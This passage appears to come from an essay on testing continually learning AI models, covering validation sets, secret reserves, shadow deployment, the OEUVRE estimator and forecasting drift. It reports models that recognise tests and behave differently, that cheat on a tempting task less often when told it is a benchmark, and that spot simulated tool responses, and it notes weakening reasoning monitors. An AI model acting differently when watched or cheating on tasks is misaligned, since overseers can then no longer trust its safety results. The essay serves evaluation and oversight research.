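This wouldn't matter much for a comparison if it affected both versions equally. But an update can also change how often the model recognises a test. Suppose two versions refuse 99% of harmful requests whenever they recognise a test. Otherwise the validated model refuses 95% and the updated model 85%. The validated model recognises 20% of the prompts as tests, and the updated model recognises 80%. The measured refusal rates are

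validated: 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 95% = 95.8%

updated: 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 85% = 96.2%

The set shows a slight improvement, although users now get ten more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as one of three ways the company checks its models, alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at recognising tests. Newer models may therefore recognise a test environment as artificial when earlier models did not.

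The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. Hsu and Arnesen compared a fixed test with similar situations from real use of Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning included statements that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

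The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as measuring respect for warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they misidentified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, which made ignoring the warning seem right. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

The gaps also varied too much to cancel out in a comparison between versions. If two models behaved equally well in real use but had gaps of 10.2 and 37.4 points, their test scores would differ by about 27 points.

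A small experiment with Anthropic's models points to a similar problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When a line was added at the start stating that the task was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer version appears 23 points better without the line and 46 points better with it. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one environment.

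Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a developer can't correct a comparison for the effect.

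Other ways of watching models are becoming less reliable too. Many companies now use one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Researchers often learn from a model's reasoning that it suspected a test, so less reliable monitoring could make the problem harder to measure.

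Kaplan checked whether models recognizing that they were being tested had distorted the October 2026 study of drift. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they resembled a test. If models hid their drift on obvious tests, the most test-like questions should have shown the least drift. But across the 30 questions about self-interest, the correlation between resemblance to a test and drift was close to zero.

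With 30 questions, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.36 to 0.36, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Nearly all the questions also looked like tests, so there were few natural-looking ones to compare them with. Kaplan accepts that the study can't rule out the effect.

How often a model mentions being tested is also a poor guide to how it behaves. In Kaplan's study, the unmodified Qwen model and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of questions. When the prompt contained 100 harmful examples, the figure rose to 75%, but the answers did not drift. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such statements had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour.

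### Secret reserves and fresh prompts

A developer can keep a secret reserve of prompts that isn't used to decide on individual updates. In the example with 50 accepted updates, the working set shows no lost refusals, while a reserve of 100 harmful requests would show about 40. If the developer then uses the reserve to choose further updates, those updates can come to fit it too, so it makes sense to use it rarely, record each use and eventually replace it. Keeping prompts secret doesn't make it harder for the model to recognize them as tests, since a secret prompt can look just as artificial as a public one.

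Rotation replaces part of the set at regular intervals. If the developer in that example replaced 10 of the 100 harmful requests after 20 updates, they would find about two lost refusals among the new ones, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 18%. This works only when the model is compared with θ₀. The previous version, θₜ₋₁, has already lost the same refusals, so comparing the model with it would show almost no change on the new prompts.

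Fresh prompts are easy to collect because the developer doesn't need correct answers to compare the learning model with θ₀. The developer can draw 1,000 recent requests every month and run both models on them.

Results from different months are hard to compare. Suppose the model's answers differ from θ₀'s on 2% of March's prompts and 5% of June's. The model may have drifted further, or June's users may have asked about topics on which it had already changed. If the developer kept the March version, they can separate the two causes by running it on June's prompts. If its answers differ from θ₀'s on 4% of them, the change in requests accounts for two of the three extra percentage points, and later updates account for one.

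Keeping some prompts unchanged avoids this extra work and shows a trend directly, but those prompts are the most exposed to leaks and selection. A developer could keep a small fixed core for the long-term record, rotate the rest, and check both against a reserve. If divergence stays stable on the core but grows on fresh prompts, the core results are probably falsely reassuring.

Chan suggests metamorphic testing as another source of new inputs. The developer specifies a change to the input that should not affect the model's behavior, instead of storing a right answer. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The developer can then make many new prompts from each old one, and the test stays valid when the right answer changes. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied this to continual learning, and doubts that it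 would be sufficient.

### Comparing the models on live traffic

The developer can also send a sample of live requests to both models and show users only one of the answers, as in shadow mode for self-driving cars. The requests are real, so a model is less likely to identify them as a test. If the developer compares the models on a request before the learning model trains on it, the request can't already have influenced that model.

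Running the second model on 1% of requests adds roughly 1% to the computing cost. But live traffic contains few examples of rare dangers, and the developer may need users' permission to store or reuse their requests. This method also works poorly for agents, because only one of the two models can really send an email or delete a file. Once their actions differ, someone has to simulate the other model's environment. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, even when the conversation is real.

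### OEUVRE

Live data arrives one example at a time, and the model may change after each one. An average over the last 1,000 examples mixes the results of up to 1,000 versions, but an average over the last ten is very noisy. *OEUVRE* (Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh, 2026) reduces this problem by testing both the current and the previous model on each new example.

Let ℓₜ(z) be the current model's loss on example z and ℓₜ₋₁(z) the previous model's. The running estimate of the current model's average loss is

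Lₜ = ℓₜ(zₜ) + (1 − γₜ)[Lₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ₋₁(zₜ)]

where γₜ is a weight between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives

Lₜ = γₜℓₜ(zₜ) + (1 − γₜ)[Lₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ(zₜ) − ℓₜ₋₁(zₜ)]

The second bracket adds the change between the two models on the same example to the old estimate. The software then mixes in a little of the new loss.

Suppose the old estimate is 0.40 and γ is 0.02. The next example is unusually hard, and the loss on it falls from 0.90 under the previous model to 0.88 under the current one. An ordinary moving average with the same weight would rise to 0.41 even though the model has improved on this example, while OEUVRE's estimate falls to 0.39.

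The best weight, γₜ, depends on how much an update can change the loss. If the model never changes, γₜ is 1/t and the estimate is an ordinary average. If an update could change the loss by as much as the loss normally varies between examples, γₜ is 1 and the software ignores earlier examples. Between these cases, the software chooses the weight that minimises an upper bound on the estimate's variance. It evaluates both models on each example when it arrives and adds the example to the training data one step later, so neither model has trained on it beforehand.

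Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the current model's true average loss if the examples are independent draws from an unchanging population and the updates become steadily smaller. A product that learns from its users may meet neither condition.

They compared OEUVRE with four existing methods, running each experiment ten times. They tuned the other methods using the true loss, which a developer wouldn't know. On simulated linear regression over 10,000 steps, OEUVRE was about as accurate as the best of them. On a task that combines experts' predictions, it was about as accurate or better. It had the lowest error with simple neural networks on two sets of handwritten digits, though the theory doesn't cover how those networks learned. In further tests, it did reasonably well when the data changed gradually or seasonally, and worse when the data changed abruptly.

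OEUVRE estimates loss, which requires labels. In principle, a developer could replace the loss with the total variation between θ₀ and each model. This would give a running estimate of cumulative drift on live requests without labels, but it would require running three models on each example. Pardeshi and colleagues did not test this use.

### Forecasting how a model will change

Fresh inputs improve the test of the current version, but they don't show how the model will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that evaluators would ideally test a learning system after every change, but they consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and learn separately for each user. They want evaluators to study a system's trajectory, the path it takes as it learns.

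Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause learning and measure what the system can do and tends to do. Comparing the runs would show how often ordinary use leads to dangerous behaviour and how easily an attacker could cause it.

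The runs would also supply training data for a forecasting program. Each record would contain the system's state, the experiences that followed and the behaviour that evaluators later measured. After release, the program would estimate how a particular copy's behaviour would change, with a margin of uncertainty. CodeBot's developers, for example, might learn that another month of complaints about refusals would probably weaken its safeguards, and intervene before that happened.

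Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could make this plan fail. One is that a learning system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its experience lead to very different behaviour. If a difference doubles every ten updates, for instance, it grows about a thousandfold in 100. A forecast would then need impossibly precise information about the starting point.

A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, and the simulations may never reach a dangerous one. If 1% of ordinary histories lead there, 100 random simulations have a 37% chance of missing it, and no number of safe runs can prove that no dangerous pattern exists. Attackers could deliberately look for histories that lead to one.

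They don't claim to know how serious these obstacles are for real systems, and they propose experiments on current systems to find out. They also suggest choosing learning rules that are easier to predict, such as those under which small differences shrink over time. Developers could add circuit breakers that pause learning or restore an earlier version when forecasts become unreliable.

A small validation set could help with several parts of this plan. In Chan's scenario of 720,000 updates a day, running 100 prompts after each update would take 72 million requests, less than a fifth of what Cursor's autocomplete model handles daily. Using the same prompts during simulations and after release would show whether real copies were following the simulated paths. If the forecast refusal rate was 97% and the rate measured on the set was 90%, the developer could pause learning and run fuller tests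 on a copy.
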